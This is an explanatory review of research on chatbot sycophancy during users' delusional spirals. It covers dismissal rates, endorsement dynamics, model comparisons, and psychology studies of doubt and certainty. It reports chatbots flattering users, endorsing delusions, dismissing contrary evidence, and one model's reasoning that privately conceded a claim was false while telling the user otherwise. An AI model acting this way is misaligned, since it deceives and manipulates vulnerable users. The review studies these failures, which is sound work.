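By the time a user in a spiral doubts her theory, she has usually written hundreds of messages saying that it is true and that she cares about it. A sycophantic chatbot could agree with her doubt or with those earlier messages, and it will probably agree with the earlier messages if she seems to want reassurance.

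The chatbot may also have more to retract in a spiral than in a quiz, where it has given one short answer that it can withdraw in a sentence. In a spiral, it may have named the theory, reported successful tests and drafted letters to the authorities, so a retraction would be an odd way to continue the conversation.

A quiz question also has an answer that the model may well have learned in training. The model has no such fact to fall back on when a user asks whether a newly invented theory has "promise" or whether a soulmate is on the way. The high rate of concessions in SycEval is therefore good evidence that chatbots yield to pressure from users, but it doesn't show how they respond when a user doubts a belief and also wants it to be true.

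### Counting dismissals in real spirals

The appendix of *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* comes closest to counting how often chatbots defend the belief. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, one of which was a chatbot message that dismisses or explains away credible evidence against the belief. They had Google's Gemini read each message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well it fitted each definition. A message counted as a dismissal only if it scored at least 9.

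Gemini classified 6,145 chatbot messages as dismissals. On average, these made up 2.7 percent of the chatbot messages in a participant's logs, and 16 of the 19 participants received at least five.

Nobody knows how accurate that count is. The researchers checked Gemini's labels against their own on 20 messages for each definition, with three people reading each message. For dismissals, the majority of readers found no examples among the 20, and neither did Gemini at the cutoff of 9. They agreed perfectly, but because neither found a dismissal, the check can't show how often Gemini is right when it does find one.

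The human readers didn't agree with each other about dismissals either. Their kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was −0.071, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict. One of the three readers saw a dismissal in four of the 20 messages, and none saw one in the other 16. Kappa can be low when positive votes are this rare, but the result still gives no evidence that the readers could identify dismissals reliably. The researchers also note that several messages labelled as dismissals mentioned no other evidence, which suggests that the count includes some false positives.

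The 2.7 percent is a share of all the chatbot's messages, most of which had no doubt to respond to, so even a perfect count of dismissals would not show how often the chatbot dismissed a doubt. The figure could mean that it dismissed nine challenges in ten, if users had offered contrary evidence before 3 percent of its messages, or one in ten, if they had done so before 27 percent. The definition also covers evidence that the chatbot raised and dismissed without prompting from the user.

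The later work on *DelusionEval* gives stronger evidence that dismissals occur. Moore and colleagues selected short candidate stretches of conversation from these logs for each kind of behavior. Team members then read the candidates and kept only those that showed the behavior, including 49 stretches with dismissals, from 14 people. So chatbots did defend delusions against contrary evidence with most of these users, although we can't say how often.

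### Why agreement outlasts the user's own conviction

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used largely the same logs to estimate what makes the next message more likely to endorse a delusion. In its model, endorsements by either the user or the chatbot can affect the later messages of both, which gives four pathways of influence. Two of these are effects on a party's own later messages, as when a user becomes entrenched or a chatbot stays consistent with itself.

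For every pathway the model estimates an initial strength and a half-life. The strength is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a message endorses a delusion, so adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. The half-life is the number of turns before half of the influence has gone, counting only the turns of the party under influence. The share left after t turns is

share left = 0.5^(t / half-life)

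The last column of the table applies this formula to a single endorsement, three turns later.

| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | about 1 percent |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | about 44 percent |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | about 8 percent |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | about 42 percent |

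The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but it nearly disappears within three turns. Suppose the user and the chatbot both endorse a theory, and then the user stops. One turn later, the user's endorsement still influences the chatbot slightly more than the chatbot's own endorsement does. By the second turn, the chatbot's own endorsement has more than twice as much influence as the user's. After three turns, the user's endorsement adds about 0.06 to the log-odds that the chatbot will endorse the theory again, which raises the odds by about 6 percent. The chatbot's own endorsement adds about 0.55, which raises them by nearly three quarters.

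The influence of endorsements also accumulates if new ones arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded. If a chatbot endorses the theory in every message, the combined influence on itself is about four times that of its latest endorsement alone. If a user endorses the theory in every message, the combined influence on the chatbot is only about 1.3 times that of the latest one. In the actual conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of an endorsement by more than seven in about a quarter of its messages, while the user's influence did so in only 3.2 percent.

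These estimates suggest why expressing doubt once might achieve little. When a user stops endorsing a theory, her influence fades within a turn or two, but the chatbot keeps responding to its own earlier statements. If it endorses the theory again in the meantime, it renews its own influence and, to a lesser extent, hers.

However, the study classed each message only as an endorsement or a non-endorsement, so "I don't think any of this is real" has the same value in the model as "Thanks, good night." In the model, a doubt can fail to add to the chatbot's agreement but can't reduce it, though in reality it may well do so. The model treats the chatbot's corrections the same way, and the researchers name this as a gap for later work.

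The classifier may have counted some doubts as endorsements, because the definition of an endorsement includes references to earlier delusional beliefs, and a user who questions a theory normally has to mention it. Human readers judged that about a third of the user messages the classifier labelled as endorsements were not endorsements.

The method tests whether the chatbot's past messages help predict the user's next one, beyond what the user's own past messages already predict. Economists call this Granger causality, after Clive Granger, but it measures only prediction, so it can't prove that the chatbots changed anybody's mind either. For example, a user might sleep less every night and become steadily more grandiose. The chatbot might respond to the change in tone by endorsing a grand theory shortly before the user does so outright. Its endorsement would then predict the user's, even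 if the lack of sleep had caused both.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* takes seriously the rival account that these people would have become deluded whatever the chatbot had said. Radio and television have long given delusions their subject matter without necessarily causing them. The model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits better, which counts against the simplest version of this account, where the chatbot only echoes the user and its messages add no information. This doesn't rule out a version with a hidden cause, such as illness or sleeplessness.

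An experiment would settle the matter, but the researchers considered it unethical to lead people into delusions. The finding about the chatbot's consistency with itself is less open to other explanations, because factors such as lost sleep can affect a person but not a chatbot. The subject of the conversation could still explain some of the pattern, because a chatbot asked about telepathy in ten messages in a row can endorse it ten times.

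### Newer models in old conversations

Most of the logs came from GPT-4o. To see how other models would have replied, Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people, most about 20 messages long. For each user message, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it generate a reply. They discarded that reply and continued with the original conversation, so every model replied to the same messages. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the replies by the definitions from the earlier study.

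The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behavior. Each of the three columns uses different stretches of conversation, chosen because the original chatbot had shown that column's behavior in them, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Dismisses contrary evidence | Endorses a delusion | Claims grand significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 22.4 | 85.4 | 81.8 |
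| GPT-4o, tested again | 5.7 | 36.7 | 45.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original replies in the top row exaggerates the progress. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, it dismissed evidence only a quarter as often. They had selected the worst stretches, so a second attempt would tend to go better. The original users may also have had features such as memory switched on, which the test left out. GPT-5.4 still does far better than GPT-4o's second attempt, which is the fairer comparison.

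The dismissal rates reflect very few replies. The 49 stretches contain roughly 470 replies in total, so Claude's 1.0 percent is about five replies and GPT-5.4's 0.2 percent is one. The rates also depend on the definition that human readers found hard to apply. The differences in endorsing delusions are more reliable because they are much larger and use a definition that readers could apply more consistently.

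These results show that the tendency of chatbots to sustain their own agreement varies by model. In this test, GPT-5.4 received conversations full of endorsements in the chatbot's role, as though it had written them itself, yet it endorsed a delusion in only about one reply in 80. The tendency is strongest in GPT-4o, and developers can evidently train against it.

However, newer or larger models were not reliably safer, and letting a model reason at length before it replied made little difference. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, which endorsed them in 18.5 percent of replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed contrary evidence in 13.2 percent of replies, more than twice the rate of GPT-4o. The table describes the models of early 2026. Companies have released newer ones since, but a user can't assume that the latest will have the best score.

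Praise has persisted more than endorsement in newer models. In the stretches of conversation chosen to test for praise, GPT-5.4 offered praise or encouragement in 61.7 percent of its replies, compared with 88.6 percent for GPT-4o. Much of this praise is harmless, as when GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller version, congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety. But a user who raises a doubt with a recent model may still be told that it is a thoughtful question, whatever the model then says about the belief.

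Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behavior when they added earlier messages from the same conversation. Each extra hundred messages raised the rate by about four percentage points, after controlling for how much of the same behavior those messages contained. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy, the category that includes dismissing evidence.

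This conflicts with *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, in which two of the newer models became more careful as a delusional conversation got longer. The *DelusionEval* result probably applies more widely, because it comes from many real conversations rather than one invented one. But a score from 20 messages is weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave in a conversation as long as Brooks's.

### Corrections in the chat app

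Researchers usually test a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, because they can automate the tests. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API with ChatGPT's website. A language model, Kimi K2, played a user with a conspiracy theory, signs of mania or a pseudoscientific idea. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half through the website, where research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four helpful behaviors, such as pushing back, and four harmful ones, such as flattery.

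On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5. But GPT-5 flattered the user more than it pushed back, with an average flattery score of nearly one per turn. Graders gave each instance one to three points for strength, so this average could mean mild flattery in almost every reply or strong flattery in one reply in three.

The study also recorded when in the conversation the models suggested outside help, which GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally often on the website. GPT-4o did so mostly early on, peaking at the fourth turn and then declining, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end. Suggesting help isn't the same as correcting a belief, but GPT-4o's pattern resembles what happened to Small, who got a plain answer that didn't last. A user who tested GPT-4o early in a conversation would have overestimated how well it would behave later, when she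 needed it more.

Tests through the API did not match how either model behaved on the website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed less through the API than on the website, though the difference was smaller. Moore and colleagues also ran their tests without the website's additions, and they warn that their method may underestimate the problem in some real chatbots. GPT-5.4 may therefore behave worse in real use than its low scores suggest.

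A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior through the API. In October, with the same opening prompts, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar factor. A user who has learned how a chatbot responds to doubt may therefore find that it responds differently two months later.

GPT-5's better replies didn't always reflect a better understanding of the situation. In one conversation, the simulated user gave in to its sound, repeated advice and reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, all while continuing to type. GPT-5 responded warmly at every step. It accepted an implausible story because the user told it, and that tendency is what makes spirals possible.

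These results come from only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders agreed only moderately. The researchers used temporary chats, which have no memory of earlier ones, and the 20-turn conversations were short compared with those in the chat logs.

### Models that recognize a problem and play along

A chatbot may support a delusion because it fails to detect that anything is wrong, or because it detects the problem but continues anyway. A user's doubt should help in the first case by pointing out the problem, but it may give the chatbot no new information in the second.

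*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that chatbots can defend the belief when challenged. The researchers created 30 fictional users based on features of 40 reported cases, and had a language model play them in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns. Each user became more distressed as the conversation went on and eventually mentioned harming themselves or someone else. In one version the user also held a delusion, for instance that the AI was a god. In the other the user was equally distressed but had no delusion. Comparing the two versions shows how the delusion affects the chatbot's replies.

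GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 confirmed it in 41 percent of replies, and three smaller models did so in 53 to 61 percent.

The smaller models usually detected the user's distress. When the researchers had models rate it before replying, the ratings were at least moderate in 88 to 99 percent of the final turns of delusional conversations, almost as often as in conversations without delusions. But this did little to change their replies. OLMo, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, suggested outside help in 37.2 percent of the final turns when the user had no delusion and in only 8.3 percent when the user had one.

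Aquilina and colleagues suspect that accepting the user's premises is the cause. They call this "narrative debt," meaning that each premise the chatbot lets pass makes it harder to object later. In delusional conversations, models that had gone along with the story for many consecutive turns were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without delusions, going along with the user was weakly associated with suggesting help more often (+0.26). The explanation is a hypothesis, because the correlations don't establish which came first, and a model that is bad at noticing delusions would both accept more premises and offer less help.

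A model's written reasoning can contain both an accurate view of the facts and a justification for telling the user something else. In Moore and colleagues' test, a user wanted to travel the world and tell people about the birth of an AI companion. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative, I am 'alive' through her love." It then told the user, "this is the mission I was born for." The model often justified such replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play, but it didn't tell the user this. Brooks's question about whether ChatGPT was playing a role was therefore a good one, but a chatbot that is playing a role may answer in character.

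Aquilina and colleagues tested several instructions meant to reduce how often the four open-weight models confirmed a user's delusion. Only one brought a significant improvement. It had the model assess whether the user held delusional beliefs and then write itself a recommendation for how to reply. This depended on the model recognizing a delusion when asked, and OLMo missed 80 percent of them. Having a model assess the user's distress didn't help, and having it summarize the conversation first seemed to make matters worse, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

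The improvement suggests that a user who asks "Could this be a delusion?" might prompt the model to make an assessment it would otherwise skip. But the researchers gave their instructions outside the conversation, where the user never saw them. A user's question is part of the conversation, and the model can answer it in a way that fits what came before.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* cites clinical work which found that contradicting delusions often fails. Guidance for clinicians recommends acknowledging the person's distress, not endorsing the belief, and steering the person towards help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were equally good at not confirming delusions, but Claude was more dismissive of the user's feelings (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Tests that count how often a chatbot pushes back don't show which manner would help a doubting user more.

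### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomized whether the user expressed doubt. SycEval challenged every answer, so it has no unchallenged conversations for comparison. The chat logs contain both doubting and trusting messages, but the users chose when to send them. *Lost in Delusion* varied whether the user was deluded, and *DelusionEval* varied the model. The studies show that chatbots sometimes defend a delusion when a user doubts it, but not whether they would have supported it less if the user had expressed no doubt.

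Researchers could test whether chatbots give way or defend the belief, without putting anyone at risk, by adapting the method of Moore and colleagues. They would take a real conversation up to a point where the user believes a false claim, and replace the next message with one chosen at random from a prepared set. The set would include messages that question the claim, accuse the chatbot of flattery, ask for reassurance or endorse the belief, as well as a neutral message such as a request to continue. Judges who didn't know which message the chatbot had received would then sort its replies into concessions, defences, praise and corrections.

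To detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent in the share of replies that defend the belief, the test would need about 430 replies to each of the two messages it compares, assuming the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The 589 stretches in *DelusionEval* would be enough if they were independent, but they come from 18 people, so researchers would need logs from more users.

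They would also have to follow the conversation beyond the first reply, since a chatbot may concede and then return to the belief a few turns later. After either the doubt or the neutral message, a simulated user could continue the conversation in the same way for another 20 turns. The comparison with the neutral message matters most. A chatbot might support the belief in 60 percent of its later replies after a doubt. That would suggest the doubt was harmful if the figure after a neutral message were 40 percent, but protective if it were 80 percent.

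## Whether people end up more certain after doubting

Even if a chatbot defends a false belief every time a user questions it, her doubt has backfired only if she ends up more certain of the belief than she would have been without asking. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the early 2000s, using written arguments instead of chatbots. They distinguish an opinion from attitude certainty, which is how sure a person is that the opinion is correct. For example, two shoppers can dislike a product equally, but one can be surer of that opinion than the other. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review co-written by several of these psychologists, the surer shopper will usually be harder to persuade, keep the opinion longer and be more likely to act on it.

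### Looking for faults and finding none

Derek Rucker and Richard Petty's 2004 experiments come closest to the doubting user's situation. They gave people an advertisement with very strong arguments and told some to argue against it and others just to think about it. Those who argued against it failed to refute it, and both groups came to like the product. But the people who had tried to refute the advertisement reported being more certain of their new opinions than those who had only thought about it.

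People can become more certain after doubting because they draw a conclusion from their own effort. If they have searched for weaknesses and found none, they can infer that there are few to find. They couldn't rule out weaknesses without searching.

This inference is sometimes sound. A mechanic who checks a used car for rust and finds none has good reason to trust it more. A buyer who doesn't know what rust looks like will also find none, but learns almost nothing from the effort, because they would have missed any rust that was there. A user who can't judge a chatbot's mathematics is in the same position as the buyer, as in the earlier example of a test that the chatbot always passes.

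Rucker and Petty compared people they had told to doubt with people they had not, a comparison that the case histories of spirals lack. They chose arguments that hardly anyone could refute, so their result supports the strong claim only for people whose doubts fail. Outside the laboratory, some doubters succeed. Suppose that 100 users are each 80 percent confident in a false theory and look for faults in it. If 30 find a real fault and drop to 10 percent, while the other 70 find nothing and rise to 85 percent, average confidence falls to 62.5 percent, so doubting does more good than harm overall even though it makes most users surer. With these figures, doubting would raise average confidence only if fewer than one user in 15 found a fault.

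A failed attempt to challenge an opinion doesn't always make people more certain of it. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, the effect depends on whether people are impressed by the evidence for their opinion when they look back on the argument. If they aren't, they become less certain.

### Fending off a strong attack

Two years earlier, Zakary Tormala and Petty had studied people who argued against a message attacking an opinion they already held. Everyone read the same message, but Tormala and Petty told some participants that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. The message persuaded neither group. People who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original opinion, while those who thought the arguments were weak did not.

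Later experiments found that resisting a message made people more certain of their opinion when the message came from an expert, but not when its source had little expertise. The effect appeared mainly in people who thought carefully about the message. People who held on to their opinion but found it hard to do so became less certain of it.

*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) repeated the basic design in two experiments, with 241 and 287 students. The students read arguments against an opinion they held and wrote down their thoughts. The researchers then showed them fake computer analyses, some of which rated their refutation of the message as very good. In the first experiment, students who believed they had refuted the strongest arguments rated their certainty at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.1 for those who believed they had refuted the weakest.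 In the second, on a different topic, the figures were 6.9 and 6.4.

The evidence for this result is weaker than it appears. The paper reports the second difference as 0.53 standard deviations, but its means and standard deviations give about 0.34. Neither experiment included students who read no message, so it isn't clear that resisting a strong argument raised anyone's certainty. Other students were told, in a fake analysis, that their thoughts supported their own opinion. In the first experiment, their certainty averaged about 6.6, roughly halfway between the averages for students who resisted a weak argument (6.1) and a strong one (7.0). Resisting a weak argument may therefore have lowered certainty as much as resisting a strong one raised it. The experiments also concern people who kept their old opinion, so they don't test Rucker and Petty's finding about people who were persuaded.

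### What this predicts for a user and a chatbot

In all these experiments, people judged how well an opinion had stood up to argument and adjusted their certainty to match. The same process could make a user more or less certain of a false theory, depending on who is arguing and who seems to win.

| Situation | What the user may infer | Likely effect on her belief in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| She looks for faults in the chatbot's case and finds none | The case is sound | More certain |
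| She rejects the chatbot's best arguments | Her skepticism was justified | More certain that it is false |
| A friend objects, and she answers easily | The theory has survived an attack | More certain |
| A friend objects, and she can barely answer | The friend may have a point | Less certain |

The strong claim, that people end up more certain after doubting, applies to a user who finds no fault in the theory. But a user who doubts the theory and thinks she has won the argument should become more skeptical, particularly if she regards the chatbot as an expert.

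A chatbot could also help a user who would otherwise struggle to answer a friend's doubts. When Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was in some sort of mania, it gave him reasons to dismiss his brother's opinion. If he had needed to find those reasons himself, he might have struggled and become less sure. This is a guess, since none of the experiments gave participants a helper.

Rucker and Petty's experiments also differ from a spiral in that their participants looked for a fault and failed to find one. Brooks did find one, his lack of a high-school diploma, and ChatGPT explained it away. Having an objection answered may be even more reassuring than never finding one, or it may be less reassuring if the user remembers that she couldn't answer it herself.

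People can also become more certain without doubting. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that certainty rises when people believe they have a lot of information and when all of it points the same way. An agreeable chatbot can give a user plenty of one-sided information even if she never questions it. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people became slightly more confident with an ordinary chatbot, although nobody had told them to challenge it. A user's growing certainty during a spiral is therefore weak evidence that her doubts caused it.

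The review also describes an experiment in which people who thought of several possible answers to a question were less confident than people who thought of only one. This suggests that a user who asks what else could explain the facts in the chatbot's argument may end up less sure of it, whereas searching the argument for errors may make her surer.

Researchers could test these predictions with a harmless false claim. A chatbot would argue for the claim, and the researchers would tell a random half of the participants to challenge the chatbot. They would then measure everyone's certainty before revealing that the claim was false. If challenging the chatbot changed certainty by 0.34 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 136 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

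### Chatbots that answer people's reasons one by one

Unlike a written message, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections. Experiments on conspiracy theories show how much this can strengthen or weaken people's beliefs.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. These are unusually large effects for a single conversation, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

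Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then varied the conversation in experiments with 2,193 people to find out why it worked. In the standard version of the first experiment, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without using facts or reasoning, confidence fell only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not detectably weaken the effect.

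In a second experiment, the standard conversation lowered confidence by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation on an unrelated topic. Among people who first thought the theory was more likely true than false, 23.1 percent ended up thinking it was more likely false, compared with 1.5 percent of those who discussed something else. A single message replying to the person's own reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

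These participants were defending a belief against strong arguments. By Tormala and Petty's account, anyone who thought they had defended it successfully should have become more certain. That may have happened to some, but average certainty fell regardless of how confident people were at the start. So challenging a false belief does not generally strengthen it, even when the believer considers it important.

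Other versions of the conversation tested the effect of suspicion. Some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and their confidence still fell by 9.1 points. Others were told to expect a debate, and theirs fell by 11.9. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points from the standard version, so forewarning may have made people slightly more resistant without the study detecting it. The chatbot was right in this experiment, but a user who suspects a chatbot's motives might be just as open to good-sounding arguments for something false.

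The conversation lowered belief somewhat more among people who trusted AI more. When the researchers combined three experiments, each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop of about two points in belief. Among people with low trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points.

Two other experiments suggest that it matters whether the chatbot responds to the individual. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covered theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. A conversation about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an irrelevant topic. It also lowered belief more than a fixed list of information did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points in the Kirk experiment.

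If the same holds for false arguments, a user who explains her doubts may help the chatbot overcome them. But a conversation also differs from a list in other ways, such as the attention people pay to it.

Chatbots can use similar methods to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 people to name a theory they were unsure about, then told a chatbot to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

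| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to argue for a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment mostly complied, and had explicit permission to invent evidence.

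People couldn't easily tell that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. They rated the two about equally unbiased. In the second experiment, one participant went from 49 to 99 percent confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control behavior after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

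The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least immediately. After a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, the participant's belief in the aircraft theory dropped to 10 percent. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief fell by an average of 19.2 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below where it started. The researchers had an ethical duty to correct the claims immediately, so the experiments don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. A belief held for ten minutes is also probably easier to give up than one someone has spent three weeks developing.

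These results show that a chatbot can make an undecided person considerably more confident in something false, but not that objecting increases that confidence further, because the researchers didn't assign some people to object and others to listen. The chatbots were also instructed to persuade, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly goes along with what the user says.

### Whether people notice flattery

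People can lose trust in a chatbot that flatters them with obvious mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), some of the 100 participants used a model that gave factually wrong answers to match their apparent beliefs. This group relied on the model only 58 percent of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose among people using the ordinary model.

Agreement on a matter of opinion is harder to notice. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two adopted the participant's opinion, and two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other was neutral.

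Among the complimentary chatbots, people rated the one that agreed as less authentic than the one that stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Among the chatbots with a neutral tone, they rated the one that agreed as more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Compliments may therefore make people suspicious of agreement.

In a summary published by the University of Florida, where Sun works, Sun said, "People can often recognize excessive flattery" (University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*). But a half-point gap between two averages doesn't show how many people recognized it. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher for warmth and praise than the neutral ones, at 4.97 versus 4.81. Sun and Wang found no overall change in people's opinions of driverless cars, so the experiment shows how flattery affects impressions of a chatbot,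 not whether suspicious users resist its influence.

Users who notice a difference between chatbots may blame themselves for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They noticed that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas but did not consider it more reliable or helpful. One participant said of the sycophantic chatbot, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." Another thought they had done badly because their questions were uninformed. A user who thinks like this will try to write better questions instead of trusting the answers less.

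Flattery is probably easier to spot when there is something to compare it with. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people recognize manipulation by showing 34 people, all under 30, eleven pairs of scenarios, each with a manipulative reply, such as exaggerated praise, and a neutral one. In an ordinary conversation, the user sees only one reply. Some Reddit users create their own comparison by asking several chatbots or checking whether one gives consistent answers, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*.

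People who can compare chatbots don't always prefer the more candid one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated chatbots with different levels of sycophancy on five-point scales. The ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic, scored 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction, while one designed to be objective scored 3.73 and 3.76.

Personality and experience don't seem to offer much protection either. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested whether traits such as how often people used AI changed how much flattery increased their trust, and found none with a significant effect. That doesn't rule out small differences, and people who use AI often don't necessarily know about sycophancy.

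### What warnings change

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing doubt about the chatbot. The researchers tried to make some people suspicious of a version of GPT-4o that they had instructed to treat each participant's actions as justified. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with it. A quarter saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat.

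One banner only identified the chatbot as AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Another added a warning about sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

People who saw either warning label about sycophancy trusted the chatbot's morals slightly less, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and rated it 0.11 standard deviations less objective. But they felt just as understood and validated as people who saw no label.

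The warnings had no clear effect on what people believed about their conflict. Participants rated how right they had been, and the warnings lowered these ratings by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The warnings also didn't make people significantly more willing to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection," but their data don't quite rule out a modest benefit. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. The 95 percent confidence intervals include reductions in people's belief that they were right as large as 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations, but increases of only 0.02 or 0.03. So the suspicion these labels created did not make people noticeably surer of themselves, which counts against one version of the strong claim.

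The test is limited, however, because the banners changed people's trust only a little and the conversations lasted just eight turns. Participants also did not have to challenge the chatbot, so they did not see it defend its answers, which they could have mistaken for evidence that the answers were right. Torres, by contrast, accused ChatGPT of flattering him and received a confession.

The researchers offer several explanations for the weak effect on beliefs. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a factual warning doesn't undo. People may also believe that flattery influences others but not them. Older research found that flattery from humans influenced people even when they recognized it as insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

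The ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' simulation treats agreement as weaker evidence as soon as she learns that the chatbot may be flattering her. The participants in this experiment thought less of the chatbot, but they did not clearly think less of what it had told them. A person can therefore be right to suspect a chatbot of flattery and still not apply that suspicion to what it told her.

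### Reassurance that wears off

The theories about attitude certainty predict that someone who doubts a belief but fails to overturn it will become more confident in it. Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) suggests instead that the doubt returns. People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress (compulsions). One common compulsion is to ask for reassurance, for instance that the door is locked or that they haven't hurt anyone.

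The answer brings relief, but usually not for long. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why clinicians discourage reassurance. In the standard treatment, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion, so they can learn that the expected disaster doesn't happen. Reassurance ends the uncertainty too early for them to learn this. When relatives keep answering the same question, symptoms often get worse.

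Relatives eventually get tired and stop answering, but a chatbot is available at any hour, and the patient can ask it to rephrase an answer until the wording fits their exact fear. Zaboski and colleagues argue that this may make a chatbot's reassurance more compelling than a person's. They present this as a hypothesis and say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with learning.

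People who experience the pattern have described it. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analyzed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. Several people knew they were seeking reassurance, believed it was bad for them and asked the forum how to stop. One had started sending their questions to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and thought the friends mistook this for improvement. Another found that ChatGPT gave more specific reassurance than a web search and felt addicted to it.

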